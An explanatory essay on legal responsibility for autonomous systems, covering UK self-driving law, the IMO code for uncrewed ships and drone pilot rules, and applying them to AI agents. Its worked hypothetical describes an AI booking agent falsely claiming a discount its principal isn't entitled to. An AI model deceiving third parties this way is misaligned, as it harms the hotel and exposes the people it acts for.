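# Who is the responsible operator of an autonomous AI agent? Lessons from the law of ships, drones and self-driving cars

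## What drivers, pilots and masters answered for, and what an AI agent changes

The responsible operator of a vehicle is the person or firm that the law holds answerable for how the vehicle behaves while running. For most of the history of transport, that was one person on board: the driver of a car, the pilot in command of an aircraft, or the master (captain) of a ship. Software can now do much of the driving, and in some cities all of it, so lawmakers have had to decide who is answerable when nobody on board is steering.

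AI agents raise the same question in offices and homes. An AI agent is an AI system that plans a series of actions and carries them out with software tools, without a person approving each step. People use agents to buy things, write and send messages, change computer code and negotiate prices. If an agent does one of these jobs badly and a stranger loses money, it is often unclear who was operating the agent. Transport law contains several worked-out answers, some already in statute, although they don't settle the question for AI agents.

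### One person, many duties

In 2018 the Scottish Law Commission and the Law Commission of England and Wales, public bodies that recommend changes to the law, began a review of self-driving vehicles by sorting a human driver's duties into six groups. The driver must have a licence. She must be fit to drive, and so not over the limit for drink or drugs. She must pay attention to the road. If she carelessly hurts someone, she owes them compensation, and she must carry insurance to cover it. She commits an offence if she drives dangerously or breaks a particular rule such as a speed limit. She also commits an offence if she neglects duties unrelated to handling the car, such as insuring and maintaining it, reporting an accident, or making sure children wear seatbelts.

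All six can apply to the same person within an hour. A driver runs a red light and knocks down a cyclist. The police check her licence and test her breath, a prosecutor charges her, the cyclist claims compensation from her, and she commits a further offence if she fails to stop.

Pilots and masters have similar duties. Under the general US flight rules, the pilot in command is directly responsible for the flight and has the final say over it. If she finds ice on the wings before take-off, she must also judge whether the aircraft is fit to fly, even though somebody else maintains it. A master who learns that people are in distress at sea must go to their aid at full speed if his ship is able to help. The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea puts that duty on the master personally, whatever the detour costs the shipowner.

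The person at the controls never carried every responsibility alone. Airlines and shipowners usually pay the large claims, and in Great Britain an employer also counts as "using" a van that its employee drives on company business, so both can be guilty of insurance and roadworthiness offences. Still, a claim against the owner of a ship or a van usually began with something a human at the controls had done wrong.

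Courts have also required fairly little control from that human. In one English case, a drunk man sat behind the wheel and let his car roll 30 feet, not noticing that the keys were out of the ignition and the steering was locked. The court held that he was driving. In another, a disqualified driver stood in the road and pushed his car with one hand on the steering wheel. The court held that he was not driving, though a Scottish court decided the opposite on much the same facts. The text of the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic is stricter. It requires every vehicle to have a driver, who must hold a permit, be able to control the vehicle at all times and keep other activities to a minimum. As of 2018, the states that discuss the convention's interpretation had read "driver" to mean a human.

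### How automation takes the bundle apart

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that does the whole driving task while it is switched on, according to ISO and SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), the standard vocabulary of the field. That task covers steering, controlling speed, watching the road and reacting to what happens there. It doesn't include choosing the destination and route, insuring the car, paying tolls or making sure children wear seatbelts. So when the system takes over, it has physical control of the car, but the question of who is responsible for the driver's other duties remains open.

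The same standard sorts the technology into six levels. At Level 0 there is no sustained automation. At Level 1 the system handles either steering or speed, and at Level 2 both, while a human supervises. A Level 3 system does the whole task but relies on a human to take over when it asks. A Level 4 system can bring the vehicle to a safe state by itself if nobody responds, but it works only in limited conditions. A Level 5 system could drive anywhere a human can. Waymo's driverless taxis are at Level 4 (Božović, 2026, *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation, what does it take*). The levels are technical descriptions and don't by themselves settle who is legally responsible. They describe the feature in use at the time and the role its designers expect the human to play, so a driver who stops watching the road under cruise control is still the driver. Nor do they rank quality. The Scottish Law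 Commission and its English counterpart noted that a Level 4 system confined to very narrow conditions may be less sophisticated than some Level 2 systems.

Those conditions are the system's operational design domain, the places and circumstances that the manufacturer designed it for. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles* (2022), the summary of the review's final report, gives the examples of a motorway, a speed under 60 km per hour and no snow. The domain partly serves the purpose of a human's driving licence, but a licence doesn't confine drivers to the conditions they were tested in. Someone who passed her test on dry suburban roads may legally drive into a blizzard in a city she has never seen. Developers told the commissions that training a system for Rome could differ substantially from training it for London. Somebody has to make sure that the vehicle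 stays inside its domain, which is harder when the limit is weather than when it is a line on a map.

With remote operation, the remaining humans work in a remote operations centre, where they monitor, assist or control vehicles from a distance. By 2021 the practice was established enough for SAE International to add terms for remote support to its vocabulary (*SAE revises levels of driving automation*, 2021). The person in the centre may be steering a vehicle or only waiting for an alert from one of many, and it isn't obvious that the word "driver" describes either job.

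Today, if a camera catches a car doing 37 miles an hour in a 30 zone, the police write to its registered keeper, who must tell them who was driving. If the car was driving itself, the speeding could be traced to at least four different parties, none of whom was in the driving seat. The commissions listed the possible explanations: the highway authority may have failed to pass on a new limit or marked it unclearly, the keeper may have skipped a software update, someone may have loaded unauthorised software, the update or the original program may have had a fault, or a programmer may have deliberately ignored the law.

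Regulators have started to assign some of these duties to manufacturers. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving systems. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must run an audited safety management system, keep monitoring performance once the vehicles are on the road, and fit equipment that records safety data.

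### Kinds of liability

"Who is liable?" can mean several different things. Suppose a self-driving car hits the cyclist.

She might sue for negligence, which would require her to show that somebody failed to take reasonable care and that the failure caused her injury. Much would depend on whether a reasonable person would have foreseen the harm. The burden of proof generally falls on the injured party, although courts and lawmakers sometimes ease it where fault is technically hard to prove, according to Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025). Under strict liability, the defendant pays even if it behaved reasonably, but courts usually keep this rule for abnormally dangerous activities.

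Under American product liability law, as Gabison and Xian (2025) describe it in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, a product may be defective in its design, manufacture or warnings, and the injured person can claim against anyone in the supply chain. Liability is usually strict. Design defects are a partial exception, because courts may ask whether a better design was available, which is close to asking whether the manufacturer took enough care.

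Vicarious liability makes one party liable for another's wrong. If an employee injures a cyclist while doing his job, his employer is liable no matter how careful the employer was. The rule generally doesn't cover independent contractors. To decide whether a worker is an employee or a contractor, courts look at the contract and at how much control the hirer exercised. The hirer can also be directly at fault for choosing someone unsuitable or failing to supervise him.

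All of these are about compensation, which the commissions insisted on separating from criminal punishment. One objection to excusing the people inside self-driving cars was that the company behind the system could reimburse their fines. The commissions thought that convicting them would misuse criminal law, because a conviction is also a public censure and shouldn't fall on someone who did nothing wrong.

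A regulatory sanction is a measure an authority imposes on a firm it has licensed or approved. It can be an improvement notice, a binding undertaking, a fine, or suspension or withdrawal of the approval. A human driver who stops in a box junction in Britain may be fined £130. If a self-driving car did the same, the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission wanted the regulator to ask the company how the mistake happened before choosing any penalty, largely because the answer could prevent another.

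### The parties around an AI agent

A current AI agent is a language model plus scaffolding, the software that connects the model to a web browser, a payment system or other tools. Nobody programs the agent's steps toward a goal in advance.

Suppose an office manager at a small architecture firm asks a travel site's AI booking agent for six hotel rooms near a trade fair, within a fixed budget. To stay within the budget, the agent claims a trade-association discount that the firm isn't entitled to. The hotel honours the booking and later finds that it undercharged.

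The developer is the company that built the underlying model or agent and offers it to others. The travel site is the deployer, the business that configured the agent and put it to work. The office manager is the user, since she typed the request. The architecture firm is the principal, the person or firm the agent acts for. The hotel is the affected third party, which did not agree to any of these arrangements. The roles often overlap. A freelancer who sets up an agent to chase her own invoices is deployer, user and principal at once. The list can also grow. Gabison and Xian separate the provider of the model from the provider of the agent, and an agent may select other agents for parts of the job.

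Several of the old operator's roles have no obvious holder here, and control is the hardest to assign. A driver who hands over to an automated driving system has still chosen the destination, and an address leaves little room for interpretation. The office manager also set a goal, but no instruction can cover every contingency. This one left the agent to decide whether to bend the truth for a discount, which was more like choosing the destination than steering.

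No general test of competence exists for AI agents or the people who use them, so neither holds a licence. A general-purpose agent need not have a fixed operational design domain, and the same product may book a hotel and then redraft a contract. No rule requires anyone to watch it make an ordinary booking.

Criminal liability seems unlikely. An employee who knowingly made the false claim might have committed fraud, but the office manager didn't know about it, and neither did anyone at the travel site or the developer, so an offence that requires dishonesty would be hard to prove against any of them. In civil law, the difficulty is that too many parties could be liable, which Interface calls the problem of "many hands". The hotel's claim may also fail before a court decides who is liable, because the hotel lost only money, and purely financial loss is harder to recover in negligence than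 injury or property damage.

Besides steering, the driver had to insure, stop and report, and no general rule requires the same of anyone here. A car's number plate can be traced to a keeper, who must identify the driver, but the hotel may never learn that it dealt with an AI agent, let alone whose it was. I can find nothing in this arrangement that resembles the master's duty to help strangers in distress.

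Lawmakers and courts have so far given the operator's part to one of five candidates:

- A named human can stay in command, either on board or at a distance, as the remote pilot in command of a drone does.
- The company behind the system can answer for how it drives, as in Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which excuses the "user-in-charge" in the driving seat and is the subject of Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Robotaxis, ADAS and the regulatory framework for self-driving vehicles in Great Britain*.
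- A licensed fleet operator can answer for overseeing journeys on which nobody in the vehicle is in charge.
- A statute can name the system itself as the driver or operator, though a person or firm still has to pay.
- The principal can answer for what the agent does on its behalf, as agency law has long provided for human agents.

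## A named human stays in command, on board or ashore

Keeping a named human in command is the answer closest to the old law, and shipping has kept this rule even for vessels with nobody aboard. In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that sets safety rules for ships, adopted the first global rules for ships that navigate by themselves or are controlled from land. The *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* took effect on 1 July 2026 and is voluntary. It says that each of these ships should have a human master, who may work from an office ashore. Drone rules have a similar role, the remote pilot in command, though European law also has a procedure for flights in which no pilot can intervene.

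### The argument for one person

IMO's Secretary-General, Arsenio Dominguez, welcomed the Code as a way to keep "safety, accountability and the human element" at the core of shipping. The announcement quoting him, IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), also described "the master retaining overall responsibility for the ship at all times". IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th Session* records a similar view among flag states, the countries that register ships and whose law applies on board: the human element must remain central, with clear roles and effective human oversight in every mode of operation.

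A year earlier, Germany had prepared a draft proposal, *Proposed Amendments to chapter 15 (Human Element) of the MASS Code* (2025), with the Netherlands, Spain, the United Kingdom, the International Federation of Shipmasters' Associations, the International Transport Workers' Federation and the Nautical Institute, a professional body for mariners. The draft's clauses on the master are nearly identical to those in the adopted Code. The sponsors wanted "trained, competent and experienced personnel" and "clear lines of authority and responsibility" between operators ashore and seafarers on board.

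The practical need for a named human in command is clearest in an emergency. If a coastguard officer notices a ship heading for an offshore wind farm, she needs to reach one person who can turn it. Learning that a shipowner, a software supplier and a control centre share responsibility doesn't help her. Seaways' *MASS*, an article from the Nautical Institute's magazine, makes the related point that no two emergencies are the same, and people in danger need someone who listens and responds to them.

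A state can also take away a licensed master's certificate, which gives her a reason to refuse an unsafe order. Maritime law gives her "overriding authority" to put safety ahead of the company's instructions, and under IMO's Code companies should preserve that principle in their safety management systems. Keeping the role of master also avoids a great deal of rewriting, because existing treaties assign duties to "the master" by name.

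Some of these bodies have an interest in the outcome. The shipmasters' and transport workers' federations represent people whose jobs automation threatens, and at the 2026 meeting the Cook Islands delegation asked how seafarers from developing countries would find other work. A human master may well be the safest arrangement anyway, but few ships yet sail without a crew, so there is little operating experience to judge by.

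### What the Code provides

The Code is not yet mandatory. Nearly every provision uses "should", and each flag state decides whether to apply it. It covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026), and excludes warships. It applies function by function, so a fully crewed ship can fall under it if, for example, its collision-avoidance system acts on its own.

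The central clause of IMO's Code for maritime autonomous surface ships (MASS) calls for "a human master responsible for a MASS, regardless of the mode of operation", and adds that the master should have the means to intervene. The Code's definition of "agent" covers both humans and software that perform or supervise control actions, so one program may supervise another, but a program cannot be the master.

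The master may be on board or in a remote operations centre. But if there are "crew or persons on board", the master should be on board too, to keep them and the operation safe. This wording is broad enough to cover a repair technician who boards for an afternoon, and the Code contains no express exception for such a visit.

A voyage can have several masters, but only one at a time. Suppose an uncrewed container ship sails from Rotterdam to Singapore, and halfway there command passes from a control centre in Norway to one in India. Before taking over, the new master should have enough time to get to know the ship and the centre, and to understand what is happening around the ship. The equipment should prevent the ship from being controlled from two places at once, show in the centre and on board where the ship is being controlled from, and keep it under control throughout the switch. If the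 ship hits a fishing boat ten minutes later, an investigator can at least tell who had command.

Whether one master may command several ships is still undecided. According to Germany's draft, a joint working group of IMO's committees had supported the idea in principle, but nobody had worked out the conditions, and the sponsors wanted to leave the question to a trial period. The adopted Code neither permits nor forbids it, though it provides for centres that run several ships. Each ship gets its own document setting out the minimum staff it needs, and adding a second ship to a centre approved for one may mean reviewing the assumptions behind the approval.

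A master who can't take over has little command of the ship, so much of the Code concerns intervention. The override on a navigation system should be simple to operate, take effect immediately, and be independent of the system it controls. The master should approve the voyage plan and any change to it, receive alerts at all times, and be able to take control when an emergency alarm sounds. The people who manage the ship, on board or ashore, should "always be able and prepared to take over the responsibilities of autonomous functions".

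Under IMO's Code, ships' systems should store their logs electronically for at least 30 days. The logs should contain enough detail to reconstruct the whole operation, including remote commands and the software's decisions, and investigators should get them on request. The 30-day minimum is rather short, because a slow voyage from Asia to Europe can take longer. A cargo owner who discovers damage on arrival might find that the first week's record has already been deleted.

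Remote operators should hold at least the qualifications that the 1978 convention on seafarers' training, known as STCW, would require if they worked on board. They should also train in remote operation, show that they can do it, and become familiar with the particular ship and remote operations centre. The UK government has begun to set out this extra training in its *RO Competency Tables*, which list what a remote operator must know, such as the different modes of operation and what a remote operations centre does. Operators can provide evidence of this knowledge from approved courses, simulators, practical training or an examination.

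The international training standard is unfinished. IMO's safety committee agreed to put broad provisions in the Code now, write guidance during the trial period and leave mandatory standards until later. The Code lets a flag state treat a remote operations centre as directly attached to the ship's bridge, which would apply the existing watchkeeping rules there. One delegation objected that nobody yet had enough experience of these centres to decide that.

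DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026), a summary from a company that inspects and classifies ships, explains that each ship's flag state must certify the centre that operates it. A centre in Norway that ran one Panamanian and one Liberian ship would need certificates from both Panama and Liberia.

### Why the law of the sea points to a master

IMO wasn't free to abolish the master, because the voluntary MASS Code can't override the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), the 1982 treaty on states' rights and duties at sea. The Code's preamble also requires conformity with UNCLOS. Article 94 of the treaty requires a flag state to "effectively exercise its jurisdiction and control" over its ships, and to take measures to ensure that each ship is in the charge of a suitably qualified master and officers. A flag state that registered a ship with no master would find that hard to reconcile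 with this duty.

The international lawyer da Luz, in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, reads the article as requiring qualified and effective control, but not necessarily from the bridge. On this reading, a master may lawfully be ashore if she actually controls the ship.

Some of the terms are less settled. Article 94 gives the flag state jurisdiction over the "master, officers and crew", but a remote operator in another country isn't obviously part of the crew. IMO's *Report of the MSC-LEG-FAL Joint Working Group on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* lists "master", "crew" and "responsible person" among the matters for discussion.

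Rescue is the hardest duty to carry out from a distance. Article 98 obliges each state to require the masters of its ships to attempt rescue, as far as can reasonably be expected of them and if they can do so without serious danger to the ship, crew or passengers.

If a fishing boat sinks with six people aboard, 12 miles from an uncrewed cargo ship, the ship's master can hear the distress call from a centre ashore and turn the ship towards it. She has less reason to hesitate than a master at sea because she has no crew to endanger. But when the ship arrives, nobody is on board to throw a line, lower a boat or pull an unconscious man up the side.

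In 2025 IMO's safety committee decided that uncrewed ships should be capable of helping anyway, as MarineLink reported. Under the adopted Code, the ship and its centre should have a rescue plan written for that ship. The rescue equipment should work without a crew, the survivors should have safe accommodation until they reach land or another place of safety, and they should be able to talk to the centre. (Survivors are presumably not the "persons on board" whose presence brings the master back to the ship, though the text doesn't exclude them.)

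These provisions stop an owner from building a ship with no rescue equipment and then arguing that nobody could expect it to rescue anyone. An owner could otherwise try this because the treaty requires only what one can reasonably expect. Da Luz argues that formally appointing a master can't satisfy the law if the design of the ship and the centre makes assistance impossible. However, a flag state may agree to waive the Code's rescue chapter, depending on how the ship operates. A waiver wouldn't remove the master's duty under the Safety of Life at Sea convention, so she could still have the duty but lack the equipment to carry it out.

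### The remote pilot in command

Aviation rules for small drones take a similar position. Part 107 of the US federal aviation rules, in force since 2016, covers non-recreational flights by drones under 55 pounds. Every flight must have a remote pilot in command, with the same responsibility and authority as a pilot on board. The pilot may let somebody else handle the controls if she can take them back at once. She must be able to see the drone and may command only one at a time. The Federal Aviation Administration can waive both limits, and has let operators fly hundreds of drones together in light shows.

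To get her certificate, she must be at least 16, understand English and pass a multiple-choice test on airspace, weather, loading, emergency procedures, radio communication, the effects of drugs and alcohol, and decision-making. She must then take a short training course every two years. There is no flight test, so someone can qualify without ever having flown a drone, whereas a ship's master must meet much stricter requirements.

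Part 107 allows a drone to fly itself along a programmed route, as long as the remote pilot can redirect it to stay within the rules. She must also make sure before the flight that the drone won't create an undue hazard if she loses control of it for any reason. This is sensible because the regulator can still fault her for launching over a crowded beach, even though she isn't to blame for failing to steer once the radio link has dropped.

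The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, applies similar thinking to larger remotely piloted aircraft on international flights. The operator designates a remote pilot in command, who is in charge of conducting the flight safely. Control may pass from one ground station to another on a long journey, but only one station may have it at a time. ICAO's remote pilot licence is more demanding than the American certificate because it requires a medical assessment and a practical skill test. In a 2011 circular, ICAO wrote that only aircraft with a remote pilot would be able to join international civil aviation in the foreseeable future. It left out "autonomous aircraft", which don't allow a pilot to intervene in managing the flight.

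European Union law does provide for such flights. The EU's basic aviation regulation of 2018 defines a remote pilot as a person who either steers the drone or, while it flies automatically, monitors its course and remains able to change it at any time. Regulation 2019/947 defines an "autonomous operation" as one in which the remote pilot is unable to intervene. A flight doesn't count as autonomous just because its radio link fails.

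Whether an operator may fly a drone autonomously depends on the risk. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency doesn't allow autonomous operations in the "open" category, which covers most hobby flights and many simple commercial ones and needs no prior authorisation. They are possible in the "specific" category, where the operator must assess the risks and usually needs an authorisation. The operator must designate a competent remote pilot for an ordinary flight in that category. For an autonomous one, it must instead allocate the pilot's tasks and responsibilities properly for every phase, following written procedures.

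In Europe, a delivery firm whose drone nobody can redirect therefore has to work out who does each part of the pilot's job. Just writing an employee's name on a form doesn't meet its obligations. The MASS Code has no equivalent for ships, because its central clause requires that the master be able to intervene. American regulators' proposed Part 108 would also make the company, rather than the individual pilot, responsible for many longer-range flights.

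### Responsibility without the means to use it

The main objection to naming a human is that she may be given responsibility without the information, time or means to exercise it. Da Luz calls this a "capability gap" and considers the term a more precise description of the risk than "responsibility gap", the common worry that nobody will be answerable for what an autonomous system does. Under the Code somebody is answerable for an uncrewed ship, but it is less certain that she could have changed what the ship did.

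Imagine a ship in a busy strait at night. Its navigation system turns to avoid a ferry and heads for a small boat that its sensors have missed. The camera feed reaches the master several seconds late, and three alarms are sounding, none of them about the boat. Her override works, but by the time she understands what is happening, it is too late to turn the ship away.

The Code attaches conditions to command. Operators should have "ample time and sufficient information" to understand what the system is showing them, check its decisions and override it. Alerts should be as few as possible and should make the consequences clear. If the ship leaves the conditions it can handle, for example by losing its link to shore, it should enter a preset "fallback state", such as stopping and holding position. Afterwards, the logs should help investigators decide whether the master had a realistic chance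 to intervene, and da Luz stresses this use of them.

These conditions are much better than merely appointing a master, but they are mostly goals. IMO's Code does not set a number of seconds for a takeover, limit how many ships one operator may watch or define "ample". Flag states will have to do so when they approve each ship. The Code also makes the master responsible "at all times", with no provision for what happens to that responsibility if the conditions fail, for example if her screen freezes. Experiments on human monitoring give reason to doubt that people stay alert while a reliable system does the work.

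In *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, Friedman (2026) finds the Code close to contradicting itself. It defines an autonomous system as one that determines its actions without human intervention, then expects humans to be ready to intervene. She questions whether any function could be completely autonomous in practice. The two provisions can coexist, because a system can act alone while a person keeps the power to stop it. But keeping people ready to intervene is expensive. An owner who must keep a qualified master and a full watch on duty ashore has mostly relocated the crew, unless one team can safely look after several ships.

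The same gap could arise if a firm named one employee as the person in command of an AI agent that places 300 orders an hour. Her appointment would mainly give the firm someone to blame unless she could see the important orders before they became binding, stop the agent and read its logs.

### No rule on liability, and a binding code in 2032

The Code doesn't settle who pays for an accident, or whom a court may punish. If an uncrewed ship hits a pier, the port can identify the master, but other law determines whether it can recover its losses from the master, the shipowner, the company that runs the centre or the software supplier. At the 2026 meeting, one state stressed the importance of liability and raised the possibility of strict liability for ships with higher levels of autonomy. The Code could still affect lawsuits indirectly. Da Luz suggests that how flag states apply it may shape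 what they and the industry treat as reasonable.

A binding version of the voluntary Code is due to enter into force on 1 January 2032. Before that, IMO plans an "experience-building phase", in which states and the industry report how the voluntary Code works in practice. In May 2026 the working group ran out of time to design this phase, so the safety committee passed the job to its December 2026 session. IMO plans to start work on the binding Code in 2028 and adopt it by 1 July 2030. Several delegations called these dates unrealistic and suggested 2036 instead, according to IMO's session report. The committee kept its target but accepted that it might have to reconsider it. DNV notes that IMO can adopt the binding Code even if the experience-building phase isn't complete.

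Da Luz wants that phase to count accident-free voyages and also test handovers between centres, failing connections, simultaneous alarms from several ships, overrides under time pressure and rescues with nobody on board. He argues that near misses and failed interventions may reveal more than routine trips, because they show when a master can no longer exercise authority in practice.

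## The user is excused and the company behind the system answers

The IMO keeps a ship's master responsible even while software steers the ship. By contrast, UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) protects the person in the driving seat of a self-driving car from prosecution over how the car drives while an approved self-driving feature is switched on. A company that the government has vetted answers to a regulator instead. Most of these rules are not yet in force.

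### Whoever vouches for the system answers for it

The Act largely follows the recommendations of the two law commissions, according to its *Explanatory Notes* (2024). It depends on the distinction between driver assistance, which a human must still supervise, and self-driving, which needs no human supervision. Under the Act's definition, a car travels "autonomously" only if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately.

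A company that applies for approval is therefore vouching that the user can safely stop watching. If she does stop and the car runs a red light, convicting her would punish her for relying on an assurance that the company gave and the government accepted. The commissions concluded that whoever gave the assurance should answer for the driving.

Holding the company responsible is also more practical. A fine can make a driver more careful, but here the driver had nothing to be careful about, and the company can correct the fault in every car of the same model. If one company is named as responsible, the regulator also does not have to argue over whether the camera, the map or the software failed, which the manufacturer and its suppliers can settle by contract.

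The rule is all or nothing. A feature that needs watching gives the driver no immunity, even if it drives better than she does. The government will draw the line feature by feature, and each authorisation must specify how the feature switches on and off, where and in what circumstances the car can drive itself, and whether somebody has to be in position to take over. (If nobody does, a licensed operator has to oversee the journey.)

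Developers of AI agents make a similar promise when they tell customers they needn't check what an agent buys or sends. No public authority has to approve the promise first.

### What the user-in-charge no longer answers for

The user-in-charge is someone in the vehicle who is in position to control it but isn't controlling it, while an authorised feature of the right type is engaged. If she takes the wheel, she becomes an ordinary driver again. If she climbs into the back seat, she keeps a driver's duties until somebody else takes her place or the feature disengages, but on the wording of the Act she loses the immunity, which belongs to a person in position to take control.

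The immunity covers offences "arising from the way in which a vehicle is driven", including failing to signal, speeding and causing death by dangerous driving. It also protects the user for a moment after she takes over. Suppose the car pulls into a closing gap between two lorries, and she grabs the wheel half a second before it hits one of them. She was driving at the moment of impact, but she has a defence if the car's earlier move caused the collision and she then drove as well as one could expect of a careful and competent driver.

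For other purposes the law treats her as the driver. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), a call for evidence on how to put the Act into practice, lists her duties. She must hold the right licence, not be disqualified, and be under the limits for alcohol and drugs. She must stay awake and in the driving seat, ready to take over within the time allowed, but she needn't watch the road. She may use the car's built-in screen for something else, since it will switch off when she has to take over, but she may not use her phone. The department asked whether to relax any of these prohibitions and whether users should have special training.

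She also has to check the car for obvious dangers before she engages the self-driving feature. It will be an offence to use a self-driving vehicle in a dangerous state if a competent and careful user would have found the danger obvious at that point. A tyre worn down to the cords would probably count, and a sensor hanging off the bumper might, but she doesn't have to diagnose a hidden software fault.

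The immunity has exceptions besides the one for transition demands. The user is still responsible for where the car is parked if she chose to leave it there. She is also responsible for unpaid tolls and charges, such as London's congestion charge, which makes sense because she chose the destination. She loses the immunity if the feature runs outside its authorised conditions because of deliberate interference with the equipment that she carried out or knew about. She keeps it if, for example, the feature runs in fog by mistake on a car authorised only for clear weather.

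The user is also protected if the government suspends the car's authorisation and she couldn't reasonably have known about it. The law then treats her as if the suspension hadn't happened.

The user bears most of the burden of proof. If prosecutors charge her with speeding, she must prove that she was the user-in-charge at the time and that no transition demand had already run out. If a demand had run out but she says the car then did not deal safely with her failure to respond, she needs only enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

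Much of her evidence will be in the car's records. The company may control them, and its interests are opposed to hers in a dispute over whether the car issued a demand. The Act lets the government require companies to collect data and share it, and mentions public authorities and private businesses such as insurers as recipients. It doesn't mention the accused driver, although the list isn't exhaustive. The regulations ought to give her access, because the immunity is of little use to her if she can't prove the facts.

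### A transition demand, second by second

A transition demand is a timed request by the vehicle for the user-in-charge to take over driving, and the time she has to respond is the transition period. UN Regulation 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane, sets a minimum of 10 seconds, with visible and audible warnings. If she doesn't respond, the car must bring itself safely to a stop. The Department for Transport calls this a de facto international benchmark, but the Act leaves the figure to later rules.

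Those rules must aim to make the demand perceptible to anyone who could legally be a user-in-charge, including people with disabilities, and to give the user-in-charge enough time to prepare and take control.

Suppose Britain adopts the 10 seconds. A commuter's car has a feature authorised for motorways in dry weather, and one morning it starts to rain. In this table, "the company" means the authorised self-driving entity, the company or individual that answers for how the car drives.

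| Time | What happens | Who answers for a traffic offence |
|---|---|---|
| 8.04 | She drives onto the motorway | She does, as the driver |
| 8.05 | She engages the feature and becomes the user-in-charge | The company, for how the car drives from now on |
| 8.12 | The car misses a temporary 50 mph limit and does 65 | The company |
| 8.20 and 0 seconds | Rain begins and the car issues a transition demand | The company |
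| 1 to 9 seconds later | The car must keep driving safely and legally while she looks up | The company |
| 6 seconds later, if she takes the wheel | She is the driver again | She does, unless the car had already caused trouble that careful driving couldn't avoid |
| 10 seconds later, if she hasn't taken over | The transition period ends and the car alerts her again | Her immunity ends for anything that happens from now on |
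| 14 seconds later, still no response | The car slows down and stops as the rules require | She does, if her failure to respond amounts to an offence |
| 14 seconds later, if the car instead swerves into the next lane | The car has failed to deal safely with her silence | The company, and she keeps her immunity |

When the vehicle speeds at 8.12, it commits what the Act calls a "traffic infraction". This gives the regulator power to act against the company, although the company hasn't committed the offence of speeding.

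After the tenth second, the commuter isn't automatically guilty of whatever the car does. The law judges her conduct as a driver's, but it doesn't attribute to her any movements of the car that she didn't cause. If she slept through the alarm while the car came to rest in a live lane, a prosecutor could argue that she was driving carelessly. If she had a stroke, she would presumably have the same defence as any other driver who suddenly lost consciousness. The Department for Transport states her responsibility more broadly, saying that she becomes responsible for the driving, including any consequences of not taking over.

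Her immunity ends only if the car issued the demand in accordance with the authorisation requirements. If those requirements call for an audible warning and the speaker fails, she can argue that the car never made a valid demand.

Police signals work in a similar way. An officer who could order a driver to stop may give the same direction to the car, by any method that its equipment could reasonably be expected to detect. If its authorisation allows this, the car may respond by immediately issuing a transition demand and passing the direction on to the user. She must obey it once she takes control or the transition period ends, whichever comes first, so several seconds may pass before anyone is obliged to comply.

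### The authorised self-driving entity

Every authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity at all times, which will usually be a carmaker or a software developer. Under section 6 of the Act, the entity should be of good repute and good financial standing, and able to carry out its duties competently.

The Department for Transport has suggested what these tests might involve. Bus and lorry operators must already be of good repute, and an operator with an unspent conviction for a serious offence fails that test. The department might also look at disciplinary records and references. To show competence, a company might submit a safety management system, a document that sets out who in the firm is responsible for what and which skills they need.

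Financial standing means having enough money to keep updating the software for the life of the vehicle, deal with the regulator, and pay penalties and compensation. The requirement could depend on the scale of the business, and a company might meet it with an overdraft or an insurance policy instead of cash. This makes it easier for small firms to enter the market. But a bank can withdraw an overdraft, and is most likely to do so when the company is in trouble.

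After approval, the company must make sure that its vehicles continue to pass the self-driving test. To pass, a vehicle must be able to drive itself safely and legally in the conditions the authorisation covers. A car that passes in 2028 may fail in 2033 with the same software because the roads have changed. The company's duty is heavier than that of a human driver, who generally keeps her licence without proving again that she can drive well.

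If the company fails to meet its obligations, the regulator can order changes, require it to compensate road users, fine it, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. A single traffic infraction allows the government to suspend the authorisation but does not oblige it to. This power is strong because an authorisation can cover every vehicle of a type, so suspending it over one dangerous software fault could make thousands of owners drive themselves the next morning.

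The government must keep a public register of authorisations that names the entity for each vehicle. An authorisation takes effect only once it is in the register. A cyclist knocked down by a self-driving car could therefore find out who answers for its driving, whereas the hotel in the earlier example could not find out who answered for the booking agent.

The regulator will depend heavily on what the company tells it, and a San Francisco case shows the danger. In October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked them into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi stopped, then moved again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. California withdrew Cruise's permit after claims that the company had shown officials a video of the crash but paused it before the dragging began, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department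 of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

The UK Parliament made it an offence for a company to give the government false or misleading safety information, or to withhold required information. The regulator can demand documents, call in employees for questioning and, with a warrant, search premises. The rules may also require the company to nominate an individual to be responsible for the information. If the company commits one of these offences, that individual commits it too, unless she proves that she took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. So although the company is responsible for the driving, an individual may also be liable for the information it provides. She must consent to the nomination, which limits the risk that a company will pick a junior employee to take the blame.

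### Why adverts may not call driver assistance "self-driving"

The immunity applies only to authorised features. A driver who wrongly believes that her car is self-driving may stop watching the road and end up in court without immunity. The European Transport Safety Council, writing in support of the British restrictions, calls this mistake "mode confusion" (ETSC, 2025).

Car owners often mistake driver assistance for self-driving. Insurers and the vehicle-testing company Thatcham Research pointed the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission to a 2018 survey of 1,567 car owners in seven countries. In the British sample, 53% thought they could already buy a car that drives itself, and nearly one in five thought they could sit back and relax if an advert promised automatic steering, braking and acceleration. Across all the countries, 11% said they would be tempted to nap briefly while using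 such a system. Only half believed they would be liable for a crash.

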